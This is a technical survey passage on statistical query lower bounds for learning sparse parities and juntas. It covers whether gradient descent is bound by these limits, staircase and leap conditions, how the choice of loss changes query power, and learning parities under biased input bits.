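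The oracle in the proof always gives the least informative answer, whereas sampling errors are random. In *Average-case statistical query algorithms*, Boix-Adserà explains that this difference matters little, citing results by Yang and by Feldman and others. They studied an oracle that draws a fresh random example for each query and returns the query's value on it. Averaging about $\log(q/\delta)/\tau^2$ of these values can replace one answer with tolerance τ, and in general a learner cannot do much better. Reyzin (2020) reports in *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* that, for parities, a learner that gets its averages from fresh examples needs a total number of examples at least proportional to the number of candidates.

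With zero tolerance, a learner could find a parity. Blum, Furst and colleagues point out that it could ask for the probability that an example is one particular input with the label −1. Under the uniform distribution, the answer is $2^{-n}$ if that input's label is −1 and 0 otherwise. The learner could therefore get the label of any input it chose, and $n+1$ such queries would be enough to find the parity. But for $n=100$ this requires a tolerance below $4\times10^{-31}$, and a random sample would need around $10^{30}$ examples before the chosen input was likely to appear in it.

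The bound is on the number of queries, not computing time, so it doesn't conflict with Gregory Valiant's algorithm for sparse noisy parity, which saves time by using matrix multiplication to compute many averages at once. For a parity of three bits, the algorithm computes one average for each of the roughly $n^2/2$ pairs of positions, to an accuracy of about $1/\sqrt n$. It first selects examples with slightly biased bits, so the average for a pair in the hidden set shifts by the same amount whichever position is the third. Each average therefore tests almost $n$ sets at once. With τ = $1/\sqrt n$, the lower bound is about $n^2/6$ queries, and the algorithm makes only about three times that many.

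### Statistical dimension

The proof used only the fact that there are many parities and they are uncorrelated. Blum, Furst and colleagues turned this into a general measure, the statistical query dimension. In the form that Szörényi and Reyzin use, the dimension of a class is the largest number $d$ such that the class contains $d$ functions whose pairwise correlations all lie between $-1/d$ and $1/d$. It depends on the input distribution. On uniform inputs, it is $\binom nk$ for parities of size $k$ and $2^n$ for parities of any size.

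Small correlations between the functions hardly change the argument. Suppose that a query $h$ has correlation at least τ with each of $a$ functions $f_1,\dots,f_a$ from this collection. Its correlation with their sum is then at least $a\tau$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the square of this correlation is at most the average square of the sum, so

$$a^2\tau^2\le\mathbb{E}\big[(f_1+\dots+f_a)^2\big]\le a+\frac{a^2}{d}.$$

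Solving for $a$ gives $a\le d/(d\tau^2-1)$ when $d\tau^2>1$. This bound is close to $1/\tau^2$ when $d$ is large. Szörényi counts positive and negative correlations separately and concludes that a learner needs at least $(d\tau^2-1)/2$ queries.

The dimension also gives an upper bound on the number of queries needed. Take a collection of $d$ nearly uncorrelated functions that is as large as possible, and query the target's correlation with each. At least one correlation must exceed $1/d$ in size, since otherwise the target could be added to the collection. The function with that correlation, or its negation, predicts the labels slightly better than chance. The dimension therefore determines, up to a polynomial factor, how many queries a learner needs to do any better than guessing.

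High accuracy can be much harder to reach than lower accuracy. One example is the class of functions that answer "yes" whenever the first bit is on, and otherwise give the parity of some unknown subset of the remaining bits. Always answering "yes" is right on 75% of inputs and takes no queries, but getting close to 100% requires finding the parity. Szörényi and others defined stronger versions of the dimension to measure the difficulty of reaching high accuracy.

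Any class that contains enough parities is also hard for SQ learners. A decision tree, which tests one bit at a time and uses the result to choose the next test, can compute any parity of 10 bits with 1,024 leaves. On 1,024 input bits there are about $3\times10^{23}$ such parities. Blum, Furst and colleagues used this argument to show that no efficient SQ learner can do even slightly better than guessing on the class of polynomial-size decision trees.

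*Statistical Algorithms and a Lower Bound for Detecting Planted Cliques* (Feldman, Grigorescu and colleagues, 2012) extended the method to problems without labels. In one of these problems, each example is a list of $n$ bits. Most examples are entirely random, but in a fraction $k/n$ of them all the bits in a hidden set of $k$ positions equal 1. The task is to find the set. The paper compares each candidate distribution with a reference distribution, here the uniform one, and uses average correlations instead of the largest one. Its statistical dimension for a threshold $\bar\gamma$ is the largest $d$ such that every collection of at least a fraction $1/d$ of the candidates has average pairwise correlation at most $\bar\gamma$.

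For parities, this is easy to compute. In a collection of $M$ parities, each has correlation 1 with itself and 0 with the others, so the average over all $M^2$ pairs is $1/M$. The smallest collection we need to consider has $M=\binom nk/d$ members, and setting $1/M=\bar\gamma$ gives $d=\bar\gamma\binom nk$. With $\bar\gamma=\tau^2$, this is the earlier bound.

Feldman and colleagues also refined the oracle. A fixed tolerance underestimates what a sample can reveal about rare events. With a million examples, a learner can estimate a probability near one half to within about 0.001 at best, but it can estimate a probability of 1 in 10,000 to within about 0.00001. Their VSTAT oracle has a sample size $m$ instead of a tolerance, and when the true probability is $p$, it allows an error of

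$$\max\left\{\frac1m,\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{m}}\right\}.$$

If $k$ is below $n^{1/2-\delta}$ for a constant $\delta>0$, a learner needs $n^{\Omega(\log n)}$ queries to find the hidden set when the answers to its queries are as accurate as $n$ examples permit. The running time of the best known algorithm has the same form.

### Correlational queries

In a correlational query, the learner chooses a function $g$ and asks only for the average of $y\,g(x)$. The earlier queries $y\,x_i$ were of this kind. A general query can combine the input and the label in any way, but it still splits into $h_0(x)+y\,h_1(x)$, where the first term doesn't involve the label and the second is a correlational query. A learner that knows the input distribution can compute the average of the first term without the oracle. Bshouty and Feldman used this split in 2002 to prove that the two kinds of query are equally powerful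 for a fixed distribution. A lower bound for correlational queries on uniform inputs with ±1 labels therefore also holds for all statistical queries.

The equivalence no longer holds when the learner must succeed under every input distribution without knowing which one it has. The average of $h_0$ then provides information about the distribution that correlational queries can't always supply. Reyzin gives the example of halfspaces, functions that compare a weighted sum of the inputs with a threshold. Feldman showed in 2011 that a learner can learn them efficiently under every distribution with general queries, but not with correlational queries alone.

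The split also requires labels with only two values. An attention layer outputs real numbers, so a query can return the average of $y^2$ or the probability that $y$ exceeds some threshold. In general, no correlational query gives the same information. A lower bound for correlational queries is therefore a weaker result when the labels are real numbers.

### Algorithms outside the model

The lower bound for parities is unconditional because it relies only on how little information the learner receives, so unlimited computing power between queries would not help. Theorists can't prove such a bound for learners that see the examples themselves, because those learners receive enough information to find the parity.

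The model nevertheless covers a large share of known methods. The algorithms that Feldman and colleagues list as needing only averages, or having versions that do, include local search, simulated annealing, *k*-means clustering and principal component analysis. Gradient descent with sufficiently accurate averages also belongs on this list. Gaussian elimination was the only algorithm they knew of that provably had no such version. One wrong label can change its whole solution, but would shift an average over a million examples by at most two millionths.

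Averages tolerate noise and elimination doesn't, but the SQ model doesn't capture every problem that is learnable with noise. Blum, Kalai and Wasserman gave an algorithm that groups examples by matching blocks of bits. It learns parities on the first $O(\log n\log\log n)$ positions in polynomial time despite the noise, although no efficient SQ learner exists for this class. Reyzin counts such grouping, along with hashing and elimination, among the few techniques without an SQ version.

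## Does the barrier apply to gradient descent?

Gradient descent shifts each weight of a network in proportion to an average over the data. Let $f_w(x)$ be the output of a network with weights $w$, and let its error on an example be $\tfrac12(f_w(x)-y)^2$. The slope of the average error with respect to one weight $w_j$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[f_w(x)\,\frac{\partial f_w(x)}{\partial w_j}\Big]-\mathbb{E}\Big[y\,\frac{\partial f_w(x)}{\partial w_j}\Big].$$

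The first term doesn't involve the label. The second is a correlational query with $g=\partial f_w/\partial w_j$, once we scale the derivative to lie between −1 and 1. The gradient contains one such slope for each weight, so each step of training a network with $p$ weights takes $p$ statistical queries, by Boix-Adserà's count.

In practice, a program estimates the true average from a batch of $B$ examples. This is stochastic gradient descent (SGD), and in its simplest form every step uses a fresh batch. The sampling error in each slope is about $1/\sqrt B$, or 0.001 for a million examples. At that tolerance, finding a parity of 10 bits out of 100 takes at least $1.7\times10^7$ queries, so a network with 1,000 weights would need at least 17,000 steps. But this estimate assumes that slopes with random sampling errors are no more informative than the oracle's least informative answers, which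 can be false.

### How little the gradient depends on the target

Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, measured how much a gradient can reveal about the target function. For a parity on $S$, only the second term above depends on $S$, and it is the correlation between $\chi_S$ and the derivative. As in the proof of the query bound, the squares of these correlations, summed over all candidate sets, are at most the average square of the derivative. Write $v_S$ for the part of the gradient that depends on $S$, and $G^2$ for the average squared length of the vector of derivatives. Adding up over all the weights and dividing by the number of candidates $M$ gives

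$$\frac1M\sum_S\|v_S\|^2\le\frac{G^2}{M}.$$

For parities of any size on 30 bits, $M=2^{30}$, so $v_S$ typically has length at most $G/33{,}000$. Detecting a difference that small takes about a billion examples per step. On 100 bits, this bound is about $10^{-15}G$, close to the limit of double-precision arithmetic. The bound holds for every architecture, so a deeper or wider network helps only if it increases $G$.

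Their experiment agrees with this calculation. They trained networks with one hidden layer of $10n$ units on the parity of a random subset of $n$ bits. Such a network can represent every parity, but at around $n=30$ its accuracy stayed at chance throughout training.

A perfectly accurate gradient would reveal even a small difference, so a proof that an entire training run fails has to assume some error in the gradients. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues cite a proof in which an oracle may adversarially perturb each gradient by an amount far below machine precision. Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, replaced the adversary with random noise. They considered gradients averaged over the whole distribution, with Gaussian noise added to every weight at every step. Even if the noise has variance as small as $2^{-n/10}$ and training lasts nearly $2^{n/10}$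 steps, no network of polynomial size learns parities with accuracy above $\tfrac12+2^{-n/10}$ once $n$ is large. Gaussian elimination would still work with noise this small in the labels, because rounding would remove it.

### Networks built to escape the barrier

A gradient from a single example isn't an average over many, and it can contain the entire example. Write bits and labels as 0 and 1, and take the model

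$$f_w(x)=1-\sum_i w_ix_i$$

with all its weights at 0. It predicts 1 for every input. If the label is 1, there is no error and the weights stay as they are. If the label is 0, the slope for $w_i$ is $-x_i$, and a step of size 1 changes $w_i$ from 0 to $x_i$. The weights now hold a copy of the input.

Abbe and Sandon built networks in which SGD reads and writes memory by changing selected weights, while fixed subnetworks compute with the stored values. They proved that such a network, trained on one example per step, can simulate any polynomial-time learning algorithm. This includes Gaussian elimination, so SGD can learn parities of any size. The starting weights don't depend on which parity is the target, and the method tolerates a little noise in the updates.

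In the model above, the network doesn't change when it predicts an example correctly. If it stored only its mistakes, its sample would be biased. Abbe and Sandon correct for this by adding random bits to the inputs. Learning parities doesn't require this correction, because elimination works even if all the stored examples have the same label.

Abbe, Kamath and colleagues (2021) showed in *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* that how large the batch size $B$ can be before SGD loses this power depends on the precision $\rho$ to which the computer rounds each slope. If $B\rho<1/8$, SGD on a suitable network can simulate any algorithm that learns from examples. If $B\rho^2$ exceeds a constant times the logarithm of the number of queries, SGD can do no more than an SQ learner. The range between these two conditions is open.

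The first condition works because the average of a yes-or-no query over $B$ examples is always a multiple of $1/B$. If the error is less than half of that spacing, the learner can recover the exact count. It can then extract a single example from the batches:

1. Count how many examples in a batch have first bit 1, and choose 0 or 1 at random in the same proportions.
2. Take a new batch, look only at the examples that match the bits chosen so far, and choose the next bit in the same way.
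3. When exactly one example in a batch matches, read off its remaining bits from the counts for that batch.

The second condition rules this out by making the sampling error $1/\sqrt B$ much smaller than the rounding error. The true average over the distribution would then be an equally valid answer, and the batch provides no further information.

With ρ = 0.001, SGD is universal for batches of up to 124 examples, and the SQ limit applies only to batches in the millions. With 24 bits of precision, SGD is universal for batches of up to about two million examples. Rounding errors alone therefore don't restrict ordinary training to statistical queries. A similar result holds for gradient descent that uses the same $m$ examples at every step, provided $\rho<1/(8m)$.

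These constructions show that no theorem can rule out learning parities by SGD for every network and every choice of starting weights. But Abbe and colleagues say their networks look nothing like deep learning in current practice. The simulated algorithm is built into the starting weights, which the designer must set precisely, whereas training normally starts from random weights. Abbe and colleagues also cite a result by Malach and others that merely requiring the initial output to be close to zero can significantly reduce what gradient descent can learn.

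### Lower bounds for ordinary networks

The query bound also leaves open whether a standard network fails on a particular parity, such as the parity of all $n$ bits, because it shows only that every learner fails on some parity. No theorem about all learners could prove failure on a particular parity, since an algorithm that always returns that parity learns it trivially. Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, therefore studied one standard architecture, with a single hidden layer of ReLU units. A ReLU unit outputs a weighted sum of its inputs if the sum is positive and 0 otherwise.

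The gradient for such a unit depends on how strongly the parity correlates with the condition that the weighted sum is positive. For random Gaussian weights, the average square of this correlation is provably below $6e^{-|S|/4}$. Training with a little Gaussian noise then behaves almost like a random walk, and any useful progress takes a number of steps exponential in $|S|$, even though a network with $|S|+1$ hidden units could represent the parity exactly. The theorem covers only large sets, so it does not apply to parities of three or four bits.

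Barzilai and Shamir (2026), in *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries*, remove the artificial noise. They call the formal connection between SGD and statistical queries (SQ) "tenuous" and give other problems on which SGD does better than the SQ model predicts. Their argument tracks the weights directly. For a single unit, each SGD step adds a multiple of the current input to the weight vector. If these multiples depend only weakly on the target, the vector moves almost equally in all $n$ directions, and its component in the relevant direction stays near $1/\sqrt n$ of its length.

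They proved that this happens for a range of networks, as long as rare, extreme gradients don't dominate. One consequence is that plain SGD on two-layer networks, given polynomially many examples, can't learn periodic functions of a hidden weighted sum. These functions extend parities to continuous inputs.

### Using the same batch twice

Another way for gradient descent to go beyond correlational queries needs no special network. Consider a unit $\sigma(w\cdot x)$ with the correlation loss $-y\,\sigma(w\cdot x)$, which rewards outputs that agree with the label. A step of size $\alpha$ on the example $(x,y)$ adds $\alpha y\,\sigma'(w\cdot x)\,x$ to the weights. If the next step uses the same example, its gradient is

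$$-y\,\sigma'\big(w\cdot x+\alpha y\,\sigma'(w\cdot x)\|x\|^2\big)\,x.$$

The label now also appears inside $\sigma'$. Expanding this expression gives terms in $y^2$, $y^3$ and so on, whereas a correlational query is linear in $y$. *Survey on Algorithms for multi-index models* (2025) describes the effect as a transformation of the label.

This can help when, for example, the label is $z^3-3z$, where $z$ is a hidden weighted sum of Gaussian inputs with mean 0 and variance 1. The label is uncorrelated with $z$, because $\mathbb{E}[z^4-3z^2]=3-3=0$, but the label's cube is correlated with $z$, because $\mathbb{E}[z(z^3-3z)^3]=324$. According to *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit* (2024), a correlational learner needs either a tolerance of about $n^{-3/4}$ for a label of this kind or exponentially many queries. By the $1/\tau^2$ rule,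 that tolerance corresponds to about $n^{3/2}$ examples. When a transformed label correlates with $z$, two steps on one batch of order $n$ examples can be enough to start aligning the weights with the hidden direction.

*The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks* (2024) showed that two passes over a batch can work better than a single pass over a larger number of fresh examples. Reusing data in this way doesn't help with parities, because the benefit comes from powers of the label $y$, and when $y$ is +1 or −1, every power equals either 1 or $y$. It could still help with attention layers, whose outputs are real numbers.

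### How ordinary networks find small parities

In 2022, Barak and colleagues showed that standard networks do learn sparse parities when the problem is small. They tried $n=10$, 20 and 30 with $k=2$, 3 and 4. Their main experiments covered 15 configurations:

- two-layer networks with 10, 100 or 1,000 hidden units, using either ReLU units or units that raise a weighted sum to the power $k$
- networks with a single unit whose response is a zigzag, a polynomial or a sine wave
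- PolyNets, which multiply $k$ weighted sums of the inputs.

They combined these with three kinds of random starting weights, three loss functions and batches of 1 to 1,024 examples. For every combination, at least one of four learning rates led to 100% accuracy within 100,000 steps in at least 5 of 25 runs. A simplified transformer and two-layer networks of the minimum possible width also succeeded, but only with batches of at least 16.

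The number of steps grew roughly like $n^{\alpha k}$, with a constant α that depended on the architecture. The query bound predicts this form, although the networks had no built-in bias toward small sets. The exponent increased on larger problems. All of these problems are also easy for exhaustive search, since even the largest, with $n=30$ and $k=4$, has only 27,405 candidate sets.

In most runs, the error stayed near 50% for a long time and then fell abruptly. Barak and colleagues gave several reasons to reject the explanation that SGD was searching at random until it found the right set. A random search sometimes succeeds early, but none of a million runs did. Repeated runs from the same starting weights took similar times despite seeing different examples, so the time depended mainly on the starting weights. Making the network wider stopped helping beyond a certain size, whereas more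 units would keep speeding up a random search. Finally, the largest change in any weight from its starting value grew while the error was still near 50%, and it grew differently when the labels were pure noise.

A simplified PolyNet makes this hidden progress easy to calculate. Divide the positions into $k$ equal blocks with one relevant position in each, and let the output be the product of one weighted sum per block. All the weights start at 1, and training minimises the correlation loss using exact averages. The slope is then 0 for every irrelevant weight, while the relevant weights all share one value $v$, which grows according to

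$$\frac{dv}{dt}=v^{k-1}.$$

For $k=4$, the solution satisfies $t=\tfrac12(1-1/v^2)$, so $v$ grows without limit as $t$ approaches ½. If each block has 100 positions, the 99 irrelevant terms in a block typically add up to a sum of magnitude about 10, which hides the relevant bit until $v$ is also about 10. $v$ reaches that size after 99% of the total time. After 90% of the time, $v$ has more than tripled, but the accuracy is still below 51%. Barak and colleagues proved that in general, for $k\ge3$, the fraction of time left after the error first falls below 49% is at most of order $(n/k)^{1-k/2}$.

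### What the first gradient reveals

For ordinary two-layer networks, the explanation lies in the gradient at the start of training. Take one ReLU unit with all its weights equal to 1, and again use the correlation loss. The slope for weight $i$ is

$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\chi_S(x)\,x_i\,\mathbf 1(x_1+\dots+x_n>0)\big],$$

where the last factor is 1 if most of the bits are +1 and 0 otherwise. If $i$ belongs to $S$, multiplying by $x_i$ removes that bit from the parity and leaves $k-1$ bits. If $i$ doesn't belong to $S$, it adds a bit and makes $k+1$. The majority of the bits correlates more strongly with the smaller parity, so relevant weights have larger slopes. Barak and colleagues call this difference a Fourier gap.

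For $n=101$ and $k=2$, the slopes have size 0.04 for the two relevant weights and 0.0004 for the others. By the $1/\tau^2$ rule, detecting a slope of 0.04 takes about 600 examples. For $k=4$, the sizes are 0.0004 and 0.00001, and detecting the larger one takes about six million examples. In general, the gap between the two sizes is of order $n^{-(k-1)/2}$, so about $n^{k-1}$ examples are enough to identify all $k$ relevant weights in one step. This agrees with the query bound, because the $n$ slopes are $n$ queries that each need about $n^{k-1}$ examples, and the product is $n^k$.

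The proof relies on starting weights of ±1 because the majority function's correlation with each parity is known exactly. For Gaussian and other starting weights, Barak and colleagues measured gaps of similar size in small networks but left the proof as an open problem. Their theorem for complete training also requires each batch to contain about $n^k$ examples. A batch that large is enough to reveal $S$ in the first step, so the theorem doesn't explain their successful runs with batches of a few examples, or even one.

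They also found that networks can learn from a fixed set of far fewer than $n^k$ examples if training repeats them many times and gradually shrinks the weights. The network first fits its training examples while predicting new ones no better than chance, and much later its accuracy on new inputs jumps. This delayed improvement is called grokking. *Egalitarian Gradient Descent* (2025) describes a method for shortening the delay and tests it on parities of 2 bits out of 400, 3 out of 100 and 4 out of 50, each of which has at most 230,300 candidate sets.

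### Gradient descent that matches the query bound

*Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems* (Kou, Gu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a variant of SGD can learn a $k$-sparse parity from about $n^{k-1}$ examples in total. The two-layer network has $2^{\Theta(k)}$ hidden units, a number that doesn't grow with $n$. Each unit computes $(w\cdot x)^k$, and its weights start at ±1.

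With this unit, the slope for weight $i$ involves the average of $\chi_S(x)\,x_i\,k(w\cdot x)^{k-1}$. The power $(w\cdot x)^{k-1}$ contains products of at most $k-1$ different bits. If $i$ is outside $S$, the remaining parity has $k+1$ bits, so the average is exactly 0. If $i$ is in $S$, exactly one product matches, and the average has size $k!$ at the start. But the value on a single example is typically of order $n^{(k-1)/2}$, so a batch needs about $n^{k-1}$ examples to bring the sampling error below the signal.

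The method uses only the sign of the slope and treats slopes below a threshold as 0. Every step also shrinks all the weights by a constant fraction. In the useful units, the sign updates restore the relevant weights, while the irrelevant ones keep shrinking and become negligible after about $\log n$ steps. The network needs a useful unit for each of the $2^k$ patterns of signs on the relevant bits. With one unit for each pattern, the output is exactly $k!\,2^k$ times the label.

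Kou and colleagues compare their result with other methods for parities of general size. Edelman and others (2024) used wider networks whose units each start with only $s$ nonzero weights. Suzuki and others (2023) trained a network of exponential width with added noise. The table leaves out logarithmic factors and the dependence on the target accuracy.

| Method | Hidden units | Examples | Steps |
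|---|---|---|---|
| Barak and colleagues | $2^{\Theta(k)}$ | $n^{k+1}$ | $n$ |
| Edelman and others | $(n/s)^k$ | $(s/k)^{k-1}n^2$ | constant |
| Suzuki and others | $e^n$ | $n$ | $e^n$ |
| Kou and colleagues | $2^{\Theta(k)}$ | $n^{k-1}$ | $\log n$ |

The two methods in the middle need fewer examples because their networks are much larger, so each example contributes to many more queries. Kou and colleagues count about $n$ queries per example for each hidden unit, or $2^{\Theta(k)}n^k$ in total, which matches the lower bound in its dependence on $n$. This match depends partly on the network's design, which sets the power in each unit to $k$ and so requires the learner to know the size of the hidden set.

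Plain SGD on a ReLU network does as well for parities of two bits. Kou and colleagues credit Glasgow (2023) with proving that it needs only about $n$ examples and a hidden layer whose width grows like a power of $\log n$.

*RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) still cites Kou and colleagues for the $n^{k-1}$ figure. More recent papers extend the comparison between gradient descent and statistical queries (SQ). *Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?* (2026) gives gradient-based algorithms that match the SQ bound for a related problem, in which the label depends on one hidden weighted sum with few nonzero weights. *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (2026) converts SQ bounds into lower bounds on a network's effective width, the number of units that respond differently to the inputs. If a network starts with too few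 distinct units, many target sets can produce zero gradients, so training can't distinguish them.

Gradient descent is slower than the best known algorithm for sparse parities, even when it matches the query bound. It processes $n^{k-1}$ examples of $n$ bits each, which takes about $n^k$ operations. Gregory Valiant's method takes about $n^{\omega k/3}$, which was just under $n^{0.8k}$ when he published it in 2012 and is $n^{0.75k}$ with the new value ω = 9/4. For $k=4$ and $n=1{,}000$, ignoring constant factors, gradient descent needs $10^{12}$ operations and Valiant's method needs $10^9$.

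## Which functions of a few bits are hard, and under which input distributions?

The junta conjecture concerns the hardest functions of $k$ bits. Many other functions of $k$ bits are easy to learn from random examples, because the relevant bits can be identified from simple averages. Hardness also depends on the input distribution, and a parity that is hard to find when the bits are uniformly random can be easy to find when they are biased.

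### The Fourier expansion

Theorists call the weighted sum of parities that equals a function of bits its Fourier expansion. The majority of three bits, which outputs the sign that at least two of them share, has the expansion

$$\mathrm{maj}(x_1,x_2,x_3)=\tfrac12\left(x_1+x_2+x_3-x_1x_2x_3\right).$$

If all three bits are +1, the right side is ½(3 − 1) = 1. If exactly one is −1, it is ½(1 + 1) = 1. Flipping all three bits flips the sign of the right side, which covers the remaining inputs.

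The weight on the parity $\chi_T$ is the Fourier coefficient $\hat f(T)$. Different parities are uncorrelated on uniform inputs, so this coefficient equals the average of $f(x)\chi_T(x)$, and a correlational query can measure it directly.

Irrelevant bits never appear in the expansion, so if a nonempty set has a nonzero coefficient, all of its bits are relevant. A learner can search for such a set by testing all single bits with $n$ queries, then all pairs with about $n^2/2$, and so on. A parity of $k$ bits has only one nonzero coefficient, on the whole set $S$, so this search finds nothing until it reaches sets of size $k$.

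### Majority against parity

For the majority of an odd number $k$ of bits, single-bit averages are enough. If the other $k-1$ relevant bits are tied, the label equals $x_i$. If they aren't tied, $x_i$ has no influence on the label, and these inputs contribute 0 to the average of $x_i$ times the label. The coefficient of each relevant bit is therefore the probability of a tie:

$$\binom{k-1}{(k-1)/2}\,2^{-(k-1)}\approx\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi k}}.$$

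When the label is the majority of $k=11$ bits and the inputs are uniformly random $\pm1$ bits, the product of the label and any relevant bit has an average of 0.246. With $n=1{,}000$ input bits, about 1,600 examples are enough to separate the 11 relevant bits from the other 989 with 99% confidence. When the label is instead the parity of 11 bits, this average is 0 for all 1,000 bits, so it doesn't help identify the relevant set among the $2.4\times10^{25}$ candidates.

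The same reasoning applies to every monotone function, meaning one whose output never falls when a bit changes from −1 to +1. The coefficient of a relevant bit is the probability that this bit decides the output, which is at least $2^{-(k-1)}$. Monotone juntas can therefore be learned in time polynomial in $n$ and $2^k$ on uniform inputs, as Arpe and Mossel (2008) point out in *Multiple Random Oracles Are Better Than One*.

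### Staircases and leaps

A function can contain a parity and still be easy. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*, compare

$$x_1x_2x_3\qquad\text{and}\qquad x_1+x_1x_2+x_1x_2x_3.$$

Both depend on the same three bits. Linear methods, which only fit weights to a fixed list of features, need at least on the order of $n^3$ examples to learn either one.

A learner that adapts its queries can find the bits of the second function one at a time. It first finds $x_1$, because the average of $y\,x_j$ is 1 for $j=1$ and 0 for every other bit. It then finds $x_2$ by measuring the average of $y\,x_1x_j$ for each remaining $j$, and $x_3$ by measuring the average of $y\,x_1x_2x_j$. For $n=1{,}000$ this takes about 3,000 queries, while learning the parity alone leaves 166 million sets of three bits to consider.

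Gradient descent can climb the same steps. Take one unit $\sigma(w\cdot x)$ with $\sigma'(u)=1+u+u^2/2$, and train it with the correlation loss and exact averages, starting with all weights at 0. Each weight $w_i$ changes at a rate equal to the average of $y\,x_i\,\sigma'(w\cdot x)$. For the second function, while the weights are small, these rates are approximately

$$\frac{dw_1}{dt}=1,\qquad \frac{dw_2}{dt}=w_1,\qquad \frac{dw_3}{dt}=w_1w_2.$$

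The solution is $w_1=t$, $w_2=t^2/2$ and $w_3=t^4/8$, and the irrelevant weights stay at 0. For the parity alone, the rate for each relevant weight is the product of the other two, so all three stay at 0. In practice weights start at random values of size about $1/\sqrt n$, so the rates for the parity start at size about $1/n$ instead of 0.

Abbe and colleagues proved that this behaviour from zero weights determines which functions a very wide two-layer network can learn from a number of examples proportional to $n$. The function must have the merged-staircase property, which means its Fourier terms can be ordered so that each adds at most one new bit. For example, $x_1+x_2+x_3+x_4+x_1x_2x_3x_4$ has this property because the single-bit terms already contain all four bits, but $x_1+x_1x_2+x_3x_4$ lacks it because $x_3x_4$ adds two new bits at once. The property is also nearly sufficient, since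 for any set of terms that has it, learning succeeds for all coefficients outside a set of measure zero. The exceptions include some functions with symmetries between their bits.

Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, extended the idea to larger steps. For a given ordering of the Fourier terms, look at the largest number of new bits that any term adds. The leap $L$ is the smallest value of this number over all orderings. They conjecture that SGD on a standard network, using one fresh example per step, needs about

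$$n^{\max(L-1,\,1)}$$

steps, apart from logarithmic factors and again with exceptional coefficients. Functions of leap 1 and leap 2 should therefore both take about $n$ steps. Since every step updates $n$ weights in each unit, the total running time is about $n^{\max(L,2)}$.

Three functions of the same eight bits illustrate how much the extra terms matter:

| Function | Leap | Predicted steps | With $n=100$, ignoring constants |
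|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1\cdots x_8$ | 8 | $n^7$ | $10^{14}$ |
| $x_1\cdots x_4+x_1\cdots x_8$ | 4 | $n^3$ | $10^6$ |
| $x_1+x_1x_2+\dots+x_1\cdots x_8$ | 1 | $n$ | 100 |

In one experiment, a network with 300 hidden units was trained on 100 input bits. The target was the sum of $x_1$ and the parities of the first 5, 9 and 14 bits. The error fell in stages separated by long plateaus. The network learned $x_1$ after roughly $n$ steps, and the later terms took roughly $n^3$, $n^3$ and $n^4$ steps. These terms add four, four and five new bits, so each exponent is one less than the number of bits added, which agrees with the conjecture.

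### How much of the conjecture is proved

On uniform ±1 inputs, Abbe and colleagues proved that a correlational learner needs at least on the order of $n^L$ queries. This matches the predicted running time, but it isn't strictly a bound on SGD, because SGD processes single examples instead of noisy averages.

Their proof that SGD succeeds within the predicted number of steps applies to Gaussian inputs and certain sums of nested products. It uses a modified training procedure in which the two layers train one after the other and an extra operation keeps the first layer's weights bounded. The query lower bound for Gaussian inputs is only $n^{L/2}$, so it doesn't match the upper bound. For a single parity on uniform bits, the sign-based method of Kou and colleagues does succeed with the predicted $n^{k-1}$ examples.

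The conjecture also assumes that the number of relevant bits stays fixed as $n$ grows. Otherwise, a function with a small leap can still be slow to learn. For example, a parity of many bits plus a weighted sum of those same bits has leap 1. The network quickly finds the relevant bits, but it may still take a long time to fit the parity.

### Changing the loss function

The leap defined above applies to training with squared error, whose slopes are correlational queries. Joshi, Misiakiewicz and Srebro (2024), in *On the Complexity of Learning Sparse Functions with Statistical and Gradient Queries*, worked out how it changes with other losses. One of their examples is

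$$y=x_1x_2x_3+x_1x_2x_4+x_1x_3x_4+x_2x_3x_4.$$

Every term has three bits, so the leap is 3, and a correlational learner needs on the order of $n^3$ queries. But the label $y$ takes five values, going through 4, −2, 0, 2 and −4 as the number of −1s among the four relevant bits goes from 0 to 4. The average of $y\,x_1$ is 0, but if the learner replaces $y$ by its sign, counting the sign of 0 as 0, the average becomes −1/8. The same holds for the other three relevant bits, while irrelevant bits still give 0. A learner with general statistical queries can transform the label in this way, so it can find all four relevant bits with about $n$ queries.

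Training on the absolute error $|f_w(x)-y|$ makes such a transformation automatically. The slope of this error depends on the label only through whether $y$ is above or below the network's current output, so when the output is 0, the label enters the slope only as the sign of $y$. Joshi and colleagues proved that, for finding the relevant bits, gradients of the absolute error are as powerful as general statistical queries, up to constant factors. Gradients of the squared error are only as powerful as correlational queries.

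They tested this on networks with up to 500 input bits, using the same four products with random coefficients. The number of steps grew in proportion to $n$ with the absolute error and faster with the squared error.

For polynomials that depend on a fixed number of hidden directions, *Learning sum of diverse features* (2024) cites a transformation of the label that reduces the leap to at most 2. Such transformations do not make parities easier to learn, because general and correlational statistical queries are equally powerful when labels have only two values.

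The loss also determines how much a learner gains from adapting its queries to earlier answers. Joshi and colleagues showed that with squared error, learning a four-bit staircase takes on the order of $n$ queries if the learner adapts them, but $n^4$ if it must fix them all in advance. With absolute error, about $n$ queries suffice either way. They liken fixed queries to a single gradient step and adaptive queries to many consecutive steps.

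### Biased bits

So far every input bit has been +1 half the time. Suppose instead that the bits are still independent but each has mean μ, so that it is +1 with probability $(1+\mu)/2$. The average of the parity $\chi_S$ is then $\mu^k$. Multiplying the parity by a relevant bit $x_i$ removes that bit and leaves a product of $k-1$ bits, whose average is $\mu^{k-1}$. The covariance of the bit and the label, which is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, is therefore

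$$\mu^{k-1}-\mu\cdot\mu^k=\mu^{k-1}(1-\mu^2).$$

For an irrelevant bit, the product contains $k+1$ bits, and the covariance is $\mu^{k+1}-\mu\cdot\mu^k=0$.

With $k=10$ and μ = 0.9, a relevant bit has covariance 0.07 with the label. For $n=100$, about 2,000 examples are enough to identify all ten bits by estimating each bit's covariance with the label. This test can't identify any of them on uniform inputs.

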